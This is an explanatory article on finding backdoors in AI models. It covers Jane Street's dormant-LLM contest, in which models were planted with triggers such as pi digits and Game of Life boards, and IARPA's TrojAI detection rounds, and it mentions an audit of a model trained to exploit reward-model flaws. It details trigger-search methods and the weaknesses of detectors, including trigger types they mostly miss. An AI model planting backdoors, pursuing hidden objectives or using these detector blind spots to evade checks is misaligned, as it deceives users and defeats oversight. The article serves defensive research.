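| Model | Entrants who found the backdoor | Trigger | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | About 15 | The first 15 digits of pi | Recites the golden ratio in English words |
| Large model 1 | 3 | A starting board for Conway's Game of Life | Works out the next board |
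| Large model 2 | None | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Large model 3 | None | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Jane Street said that the warm-up trigger was broader than it had intended and often fired on general mentions of pi. The digits of pi may rarely have worked. A participant in the support thread typed pi to six lengths and collected about 1,200 outputs, of which 8 contained the golden ratio. Only one of the six versions had the planted trigger's 15 digits, and even if it produced all eight successes, it would have worked only 4% of the time. An entrant who guessed the trigger exactly could therefore have tried it a few times, seen no effect and discarded it.

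### Exaggerating the difference

An astrophysicist who entered the contest describes how he found the first large model's backdoor in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. He began with the warm-up model, which turned out to be an altered version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model. He subtracted the public model's weights from the warm-up's and then exaggerated the difference:

W(α) = W_public + α × (W_warm-up − W_public)

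Setting α to 0 gives the public model, and setting it to 1 gives the warm-up model. If a weight is 0.20 in the public model and 0.23 in the warm-up model, setting α to 5 changes it to 0.20 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.35.

At about that setting, the model consistently recited the golden ratio, while at 10 it produced gibberish. The recitation suggested a mathematical trigger, and the astrophysicist soon found that questions about pi made the unexaggerated model recite the golden ratio too.

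*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that a team of two got the same recitation from blank prompts. Blank prompts can therefore expose a hidden behaviour before anyone has a clue to the trigger. The pair had first tried an approach inspired by the Microsoft scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues, but their approach found nothing interesting on the warm-up model.

Once the pair knew the behaviour, they had the same task as entrants in the earlier contests and could use the same token-swapping search (GCG). It quickly found strings that produced the golden ratio. The four strings they list as working on their own all contain "pi", although the search started from random tokens. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, however, such searches found strings that did not resemble the planted triggers. The warm-up model's overly broad trigger may explain the difference, since a search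 is more likely to find a string on a broad topic than one particular sentence.

### How one entrant found the Game of Life

Exaggerating the changes in a 671-billion-parameter model means running it, which the astrophysicist couldn't afford to do at length. He had spent most of a month on prompts and activations without success. On the last day he turned to the weights, which he could analyse without running the model:

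1. He subtracted the weights of the public DeepSeek-V3 from those of the first large model. Only three kinds of weight table had changed, all in the attention mechanism.
2. He split each table of differences into its main directions of change, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
3. He compared these directions with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and listed the closest matches.
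4. He looked for layers whose main directions resembled one another. Layers 3, 4 and 5 did, and their lists all featured tokens with a capital O, often after a full stop.
5. He gave the tokens, and prompts built from them, to Google's Gemini and asked it to look for a pattern.

The third step turns numbers into words. For example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers each, (0.9, 0.1) for "O" and (0.1, 0.9) for "tree", and the main direction of change was (1, 0). Multiplying each number in an embedding by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives 0.9 for "O" and 0.1 for "tree", so "O" goes to the top of the list.

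After a few rounds with Gemini, he tried a three-by-three grid of Os and full stops. The model went through the nine cells one by one, gave a count and a new symbol for each, and printed a new grid. It was running the Game of Life, in which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three.

Only the first step needed a clean base model, but the later steps relied on its result. The astrophysicist thinks the backdoor's tokens might also show up in the full weights, though less clearly, because the model's ordinary structure would be mixed in with them. He does not report testing this.

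Many models on public sites are fine-tuned versions of a known original, so a defender can often do the same subtraction. This doesn't work for a model trained from scratch, because there is no original to subtract. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by researchers who trained a few hundred backdoored models, also argues that the low-compute fine-tuning common in research is an unrealistic attack, because a model altered so crudely would be unlikely to reach production.

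The method didn't work on the other two large models, even with the original available. Their changes in the first layer pointed mainly to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which gave little clue to a trigger. The astrophysicist ran out of time, but no other entrant fully identified those backdoors either.

### Wrong answers for the same model

Several other entrants thought they had found the first large model's backdoor. Their evidence was often detailed.

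| Claimed trigger | Evidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The date "October 2025" in the system prompt | The model agreed to a request it normally refused, and other dates had no such effect | No |
| A year or time in the system prompt | The model's login code stopped protecting passwords, repeatedly | No |
| A string of fragments found by computer search | The model fell into a loop, and searches for the same loop failed on other models | No |
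| A grid of Os and full stops | The model worked out the next Game of Life board | Yes |

The first claim came in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* from Kruger (2026), who announced on 23 March that he had solved every model. He had recorded more than 5,000 test prompts over six weeks, rented powerful processors to analyse the weights, and had five AI models debate the findings. Another entrant replied that he had "completely solved the challenge". On 12 May, Kruger withdrew his answers, writing "I was wrong, on all three". His warm-up answer was also wrong.

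His main test was to ask a model to write a hostile phrase 100 times. The large models refused by default but complied after certain system prompts, which he took for a signal that the organisers had built in. He now thinks the underlying model was just playing the roles he gave it.

Kruger had also used the method that led to the Game of Life. His analysis of the first model's weights produced many full stops and Os, which were the right evidence, but he dismissed them as noise because such tokens are common. He chose "October" instead, partly because one of the backdoors' creators had listed Anthropic's sleeper-agents paper among his interests, and that paper's best-known backdoor depends on the date.

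The second claim also involved dates. In *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, tushardahiya asked the first model for code to check a login. With no system prompt, the code hashed the password (scrambled it so that the database needn't store the original). When the system prompt gave the current year as 2020, 2024, 2025 or 2030, the code compared plain passwords. With 2026, it hashed them again. Removing a colon from the system prompt, or moving the sentence about the year into the user's message, also restored the hashing.

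These looked like signs of a precise trigger, and tushardahiya was confident of having found a real one. But a system prompt of only "Hello." had the same effect as the four years. Many kinds of small changes could probably switch the model between the two ways of writing the code.

### What a claimed discovery needs

Both entrants had checked that their results were repeatable. That rules out chance, but a clean model's quirks are repeatable too. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 makes a clean model do something strange. Someone who tries 5,000 prompts will find about five such prompts, and all five may produce the same strange behaviour every time they are rerun.

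Running the same prompt on the clean original exposes quirks that the two models share. Jane Street said that many entrants had been misled when its models, greeted with "hello claude", identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude. This is a well-documented behaviour of DeepSeek models. Comparing models from the same contest helps for the same reason. A fake request to a software tool made the second large model answer in an unusual format, and tushardahiya thought the request might be its trigger until the same prompt produced that format in the first model.

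A difference from the original doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because fine-tuning has side effects. The warm-up model also called itself Claude when greeted that way, while its public original correctly identified itself as Qwen. This behaviour had nothing to do with the golden ratio. In the discussion *Warmup task*, fremko suggested that the fine-tuning data might include text written by Claude.

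The third claim in the table shows how a careful control can miss this problem. The two-person team exaggerated some of each large model's changes and noticed words that the model then tended to repeat. They guessed that the hidden behaviour was endless repetition of a particular word, "ODE" for the first model, and searched for strings that caused it. Searches for one model's word worked much less well on another model, and the team found no reliable triggers on the public DeepSeek-V3.

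Each word came from the model's own weight changes, so it was likely to be specific to that model whether the backdoor or a side effect produced it. A better control would have been a copy of DeepSeek-V3 fine-tuned the same way without a backdoor, but entrants didn't have one.

The team was more confident about the third large model, because weight analysis, exaggeration and ordinary prompting all pointed to loops involving "REF". However, the three findings were not independent, because the first two methods started from the same weight changes and the team built its prompts from words those methods had found. Jane Street credited nobody with identifying this model's backdoor, but it hasn't published the answer, so the team may still have found part of it.

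A search that finds nothing also needs a control. fremko compared how the warm-up model and its original processed every token in the vocabulary, and no token stood out. To interpret this result, fremko planted three triggers in another copy of Qwen: two emoji and a phrase of four nonsense words. The same comparison put both emoji in the top 0.3% of tokens. The phrase, which the model processes as 11 common fragments, scored 0.91 against a median of 0.87, too close to stand out from ordinary tokens. The method could find single-token triggers but not longer ones, and fremko correctly concluded that the warm-up's trigger was a sequence of tokens.

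The Game of Life claim was convincing because it predicted complicated answers to new inputs. The astrophysicist's account shows the first model's output for two boards, and all 18 cells are correct. If each cell were a coin toss, the chance of that would be about 1 in 260,000. He also gave the first board to the second large model, which treated it as a drawing of a diamond. The first model responded normally to a different grid of Xs and full stops, and to the original board when "Solve this:" came before it. These results would have been strong evidence of a hidden behaviour even if Jane Street had never published the answer.

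### Audits with less to go on

Jane Street's entrants knew that every model had a backdoor. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) tests whether a team can tell which of two similar models has a hidden harmful behaviour. One team trains both models and a second team has to pick the harmful one, so guessing would be right half the time. On small image classifiers, methods based on adversarial attacks always picked the right model, but they used hints from the first team. On language models, the second team again needed hints about the kind of behaviour to look for. Having a clean model for comparison therefore wasn't enough. Jane Street's entrants had similar trouble when they compared their models with DeepSeek-V3 and found a dozen suspicious differences.

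Anthropic's researchers ran a blind audit in 2025 on a language model that had a hidden objective but no trigger. They had taught it about flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or the training that produced it, and three found the objective. The teams examined the model's internal activity, searched its training data and tried prompts designed to expose the objective. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes one such method, in which the model writes both sides of a conversation. The simulated user sometimes revealed information that the assistant wouldn't.

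Three of the four teams succeeded, a far better result than on Jane Street's large models, but the audit was easier in two ways. A model with a hidden objective can pursue it in any conversation, so investigators can collect evidence from ordinary prompts. Such prompts rarely reveal a backdoor. The successful teams could also read the training data, which Jane Street didn't release. The team that failed had neither the data nor the weights.

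## The TrojAI testing programme

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran TrojAI from 2020 to the end of 2024. A few funded teams wrote software to detect backdoors, and government testers ran it on thousands of models the teams had never seen. Jane Street's contest, by contrast, had about 100 entrants working on a handful of models.

IARPA wanted software that could check a finished model before it was used, without access to its training data. The agency's *TrojAI* web page lists four lead contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the defence contractor Peraton and SRI International. Each worked with universities or other partners. NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories built the models and ran the tests.

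### Hidden models and a public leaderboard

TrojAI ran in rounds, each with its own kind of model. A typical detection round worked as follows:

1. The testers trained a new collection of models, about half of them with backdoors.
2. They published some of the models with labels, so that teams could develop their detectors.
3. They kept the others secret, in a test set and usually also a holdout set.
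4. A team uploaded its detector as a self-contained software package.
5. NIST's server ran the package on the test set, with no network connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard.

This is a sequestered test, which prevents teams from studying the test models by hand. Reese and colleagues considered sending the models to the teams instead, but decided against it because people might then solve the problem themselves, and the programme needed software that worked without human help.

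The software also had to be fast. In the August 2022 round, a detector had 10 minutes per model, while existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse would have taken 50 hours on average. A team from Purdue University reduced its scanner's running time to a few hundred seconds, partly by selecting the most likely pairs of original and target labels before searching for a trigger.

Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could in principle have learned about the test set by trial and error. The holdout set was meant to reveal this. Over time the testers published fewer labelled models, because a real buyer is unlikely to have many. The first round came with 1,000, while some later rounds came with one clean model and one backdoored model.

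Anyone could enter, though fewer outsiders did than the organisers had hoped. The models have been useful to other researchers. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, programme manager Kristopher Reese says that the Alan Turing Institute, which had no part in TrojAI, used the programme's data to develop a kind of firewall for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

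### From road signs to language models

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds after an initial "round0". The first four used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, from April 2024, large language models. Two rounds tested repair instead of detection.

The testers made the triggers more varied over time. In the early rounds, they pasted a road sign onto a street scene and added a coloured polygon as the trigger. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. The testers also put polygons on other signs without changing the labels, so that a model had to learn the exact combination. Other triggers tinted the whole picture, like a photo filter, so there was no patch to find. In object detection, a trigger could make a model overlook one zebra in a herd.

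The table gives the best AUROC for ten rounds from the chapters on detection methods in Reese and colleagues' report.

| Round | Models | Number in test set | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 100 | 91% |
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 288 | 93% |
| April 2021 | Text classifiers (sentiment) | 480 | 94% |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 144 | 96% |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 216 | 99% |
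| February 2023 | Object detectors | 185 | 93% |
| July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 238 | 100% |
| August 2023 | Question-answering models | 240 | 99% |
| February 2024 | Detectors of malicious network traffic | 48 | 72% |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 100% |

These scores are high, but the best score in a round is a poor guide to how a typical detector did. In the first object-detection round, in August 2022, ten teams or sub-teams produced 70 detectors that met the testers' standard for further study, which included an AUROC of at least 85%. In the second, in February 2023, the models came from more varied datasets and architectures, and only one team met the standard. ICSI's weight-statistics detector scored 75% in that round, compared with 99% on small malware detectors two months earlier.

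The low score for network traffic shows that small models aren't always easy to check. The testers also mislabelled some poisoned models as clean in the March 2021 text round, and they left that round out of their later analysis.

### Why the language models were easy

Several teams scored 100% on the first language-model round. If six of the 12 test models had backdoors, random ranking would put all six above the clean ones only once in 924 times, so the scores weren't luck. But a detector with a true AUROC of 95% could get a perfect score quite often on so few models.

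The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Each made the model respond to a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed text, and the models had learned these phrases so thoroughly that their outputs revealed them. Given only "mercury", for example, the model completed the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer".

BAIT, the Purdue team's detector, searches for the fixed text rather than the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the text's possible first word, adding it to a set of ordinary prompts and checking which continuation has the highest probability under the model across all of them. In one of the team's own tests, the fixed text was "Michael! He is the best!" After "Michael", a clean model's continuation would depend on whether the prompt was about cooking or tax, while a backdoored model tends to continue with "! He is the best!" in both cases.

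Without any changes, BAIT scored 100% again on a revised version of the round. In its inventors' tests on 125 models, it had an average AUROC of 98%, against 61% for methods they had adapted from other tasks. It is a strong method for detecting backdoors that make a model produce a fixed text, but many harmful behaviours don't involve a fixed text.

The testers realised that their triggers were too easy and changed the behaviour they caused. In newer models, the trigger made the model answer the question correctly and then add an advertisement for an invented product related to the question. The models made up advertisements that were not in their training data, so there was no single text for a detector to recover. The October 2024 detection round had 136 hidden test models, but neither of the report's chapters on detection methods gives a score for it.

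### Detectors that learn the round

A detector that scores well in one round may recognise backdoors in general, or only the ones the testers made for that round. The testers checked this by running detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two.

Most detectors did noticeably worse on sets of models other than the one they were built for. A detector from Arm and the University of California San Diego did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. SRI's February detector did well on the February models but not on the earlier ones. The best sign of progress came from Purdue and Rutgers. Their August detectors did poorly on the February models, but some of their February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

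This was a mild test because all three rounds involved classifying images made by the same testers. A detector built for images couldn't run on text models, and Reese and colleagues report that adapting a method to a new kind of model took the teams significant work.

The testers also looked for overfitting within the February 2021 round. Three early entries from Purdue and Rutgers did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones, a typical sign that a detector has memorised its examples. The next entry did worse on the published models and better on the hidden ones. The teams examined did not score significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that they had learned the test set through repeated submissions. The leaderboard scores are therefore a fairly trustworthy measure of performance on new models from the same round.

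### Sensitivity to how a model was trained

The testers then looked at which models the better detectors got wrong. They compared the detectors' verdicts across settings such as trigger type, number of classes and length of training, and found some large differences.

| Round | Comparison | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021, finding names in text | One particular word trigger / other models | 47% / 90% |
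| January 2022, mixed language tasks | One type of phrase trigger / other models | 32% / 86% |
| August 2022, object detection | Trigger changes an object's label / other models | 67% / 89% |
| August 2022, object detection | Four or more passes through the training data / fewer | 75% / 94% |
| September 2022, image classification | Fewer than 15 classes / more | 76% / 87% |

The January 2022 result is the most worrying for a defender. The detectors in this comparison had an average AUROC of 88%, but they correctly classified only a third of the models with one type of trigger. An attacker who knew this could choose that trigger.

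The choice of architecture and source dataset made little difference to the detectors' accuracy in most of the rounds studied, although the detectors had usually been trained on examples of the same architectures.

The effects of training were inconsistent. Backdoors were harder to detect in models with lower accuracy in February 2021, but in models with higher accuracy in September 2022. Reese and colleagues suggest that changes in the detectors, the models or the balance of the dataset could explain this. Many settings also varied together, so testers can't tell which one caused a difference by comparing two groups of models. The February 2021 round allowed about 900 million combinations of settings, but the testers had only about 300 models to analyse.

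To separate the effects, the testers trained a decision tree to imitate each detector and measured how much each setting influenced the tree. The trees matched the detectors closely, usually scoring 95% or more. But the testers set no limit on the trees' depth and scored them on the same data used to build them, so some of that agreement may be memorisation. The raw differences in the table don't depend on the trees, so they are better evidence that a detector can have a serious weakness that its average score doesn't show.

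### Combining detectors

A defender may do better by using several detectors if they fail on different models. In this invented example, weight analysis and trigger inversion each rank one clean model above one backdoored model.

| Model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Backdoored B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Clean C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
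| Clean D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Each detector ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 75%. The average ranks all four correctly.

The testers combined real entries in several ways, including "stacking", in which a further classifier learns how to weigh the detectors' scores. Reese and colleagues report that stacking improved results on the test data and that combinations drawn from several teams beat those from a single team. This makes sense because detectors from one team often share a method and are likely to fail on the same models. The gains were less reliable on the holdout data. A stacked detector has to learn its weights from labelled models, and it can overfit at this step too.

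### Backdoors that usually fail

TrojAI's testers used only backdoors that worked reliably. Attackers don't always need that reliability. If a trigger works 10% of the time and the attacker can try it 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 88%. A weak backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave a fainter trace.

The testers had trained thousands of models that did not meet their standards or were not needed for a round. They used some of these to see whether detectors built for strong backdoors could find weak ones.

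The first experiment used question-answering models from the August 2023 round. To enter the official test, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 both on ordinary questions and at giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. The scores measure overlap with the expected answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. For this experiment, the testers kept the first requirement but selected models that failed the second. Most of these scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered questions, and none scored above 0.6.

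They then ran every detector that teams had submitted to the round by March 2024. AUROC fell by a median of less than 5 percentage points. Detectors that were better on strong backdoors didn't lose noticeably more or less than the others.

This is a surprisingly good result for defenders. Poisoning may leave a trace in the weights even when the model doesn't learn the trigger well. A less encouraging explanation is that the detectors partly respond to the testers' procedure for training poisoned models, which they also used to train the weak models.

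The second experiment used large language models from the April 2024 round, where official backdoors had to work more than 95% of the time. The testers found 12 models in which every trigger fell below that level, and ran the best detector from each team on them. Four of the detectors had scored 100% on the official test. Their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

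Twelve models are too few to show which of the four detectors performed best. If the testers compared them with six clean models, for example, each AUROC rested on only 72 pairs, and random guessing would score below 35% or above 65% about a third of the time. But a fall from 100% to roughly 50% is too large to dismiss as noise. A trigger that worked 90% of the time would still have counted as "weak". A detector that relies on a model producing a fixed text with near-certain probability may fail when that probability is only slightly lower.

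### Reading a backdoor from the inside

Another experiment on the April 2024 models tested whether a backdoor's activity is visible inside the model while it is happening. The testers used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They built one for each layer of the model:

1. Collect the activations for inputs on which the trigger works, and average them.
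2. Do the same for inputs that have no trigger or don't produce the attacker's text.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction that points from normal behaviour towards backdoored behaviour.
4. Score a new input by how far its activations lie along that direction.

Suppose the activations were just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) when the backdoor is active and (1, 1) when it isn't. The direction is (2, 0), so the second number doesn't affect the score. An input with activations (2.8, 5) scores 2 × 2.8 = 5.6, close to the active average of 6 and far from the inactive average of 2.

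A probe could succeed just by recognising the trigger's words. The testers therefore built a second set of probes using ordinary inputs that contained false triggers, which are similar phrases that shouldn't set off the backdoor. At the model's input, these probes did no better than guessing. For almost all the backdoors, their performance levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers, which suggests that the hidden behaviour is largely determined by then.

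Using the best layer for each backdoor, the testers measured an average AUROC of 93.5%, but the backdoors fell into two groups. The average was 99.8% when the attacker's text came immediately after the trigger in the training examples, and 86.5% when it came at a random point later in the text. Where the text was placed affected AUROC far more than the length of the trigger, the share of poisoned data or any other training setting the testers examined.

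The comparison shows how much a detection score can depend on a detail of the attack that a defender would never see. Even 86.5% somewhat overstates how well the method would work as a practical defence, because the probe needs examples of the trigger working, and a defender who had those would already know about the backdoor. Probes are more useful here for studying where a backdoor operates, or possibly for monitoring for one that someone has already found.

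### Natural trojans and false alarms

A natural trojan is a trigger-like weakness that a model learned from ordinary data, with no attacker involved. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass because most of its pictures of cows show them in fields. A patch of grass might then lead the model to label a picture of something else as a cow. A scanner could mistake that patch for a planted trigger.

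The Purdue team found that in object detectors, patches optimised against clean models could succeed more than 50% of the time. Its scanner's reconstructions of real triggers were often imperfect and succeeded only 50–70% of the time. No cut-off on success rate alone would separate the two, so the scanner also used the model's confidence in each object it detected.

Natural trojans were especially common in the August 2020 round, where the clean models had not been trained to resist adversarial examples. The testers later found that the amount of this adversarial training in clean models sometimes correlated with false alarms. A detector's false-alarm rate may therefore depend on how developers train clean models.

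Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI overcame this problem by using statistical techniques and probing models with patches. That seems too optimistic, since they also call false positives a persistent challenge and list finding better ways to distinguish natural weaknesses from planted ones as future research. They are right, though, that a natural trojan is worth finding. An attacker who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger, so the buyer may want to fix the model even if nobody tampered with it.

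False alarms are a bigger problem outside the programme, as in the earlier example of a public repository where few models have backdoors. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a scan of 100,000 models, it would flag 95 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones, so only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. The detector would still narrow the search, because a flagged model is almost 19 times as likely to be backdoored as a randomly chosen one.

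The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. TrojAI could not have confirmed a rate that low in a single test. Its largest test set had 504 models, about half of them clean, and even a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean models would have about an 8% chance of flagging none of the clean models in that set.

Running a second detector on the flagged models would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, both detectors would flag about 90 backdoored models and 250 clean ones, so 27% of the alarms would be correct. Natural trojans make this figure optimistic, because a clean model with a real weakness is likely to set off both detectors.

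### Feasible for which models?

The executive summary of Reese and colleagues' report has a section headed "Reducing the Trojan Threat is Feasible, but not Simple". It also contains their warning, quoted earlier, that traditional detection is obsolete for large language models. Both statements seem to contradict the perfect detection scores on language models that appear alongside them.

The two conclusions differ mostly because they concern different models and attacks. TrojAI's results support the claim of feasibility for small and medium-sized models when the defender has examples of similar backdoors. The perfect language-model scores came from a few models with fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. The warning about large language models concerns triggers that depend on a concept or the course of a conversation, which are much harder to search for. The warning is reasonable, but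 TrojAI barely tested such triggers, so its results don't justify the word "obsolete".

Language models made up 194 of TrojAI's 19,264 models, or 1%, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. Jane Street's large models had about 75 times as many parameters. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the programme did not cover frontier-size models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents. Its detection scores therefore do not directly measure how well detection works on the systems that companies and governments were adopting by 2026.

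Computing time is a large part of the reason. Even a simple image classifier took the testers 5–10 hours to train on a powerful processor, and a fair test needs many models of each kind. In his interview with SIGNAL Media, Reese hoped that some organisation would become an "Underwriters Lab" for AI models and check them before governments buy them. Such a laboratory would need clean and backdoored test models similar in size and design to the ones it was certifying, so that it could judge how far to trust its own detectors.
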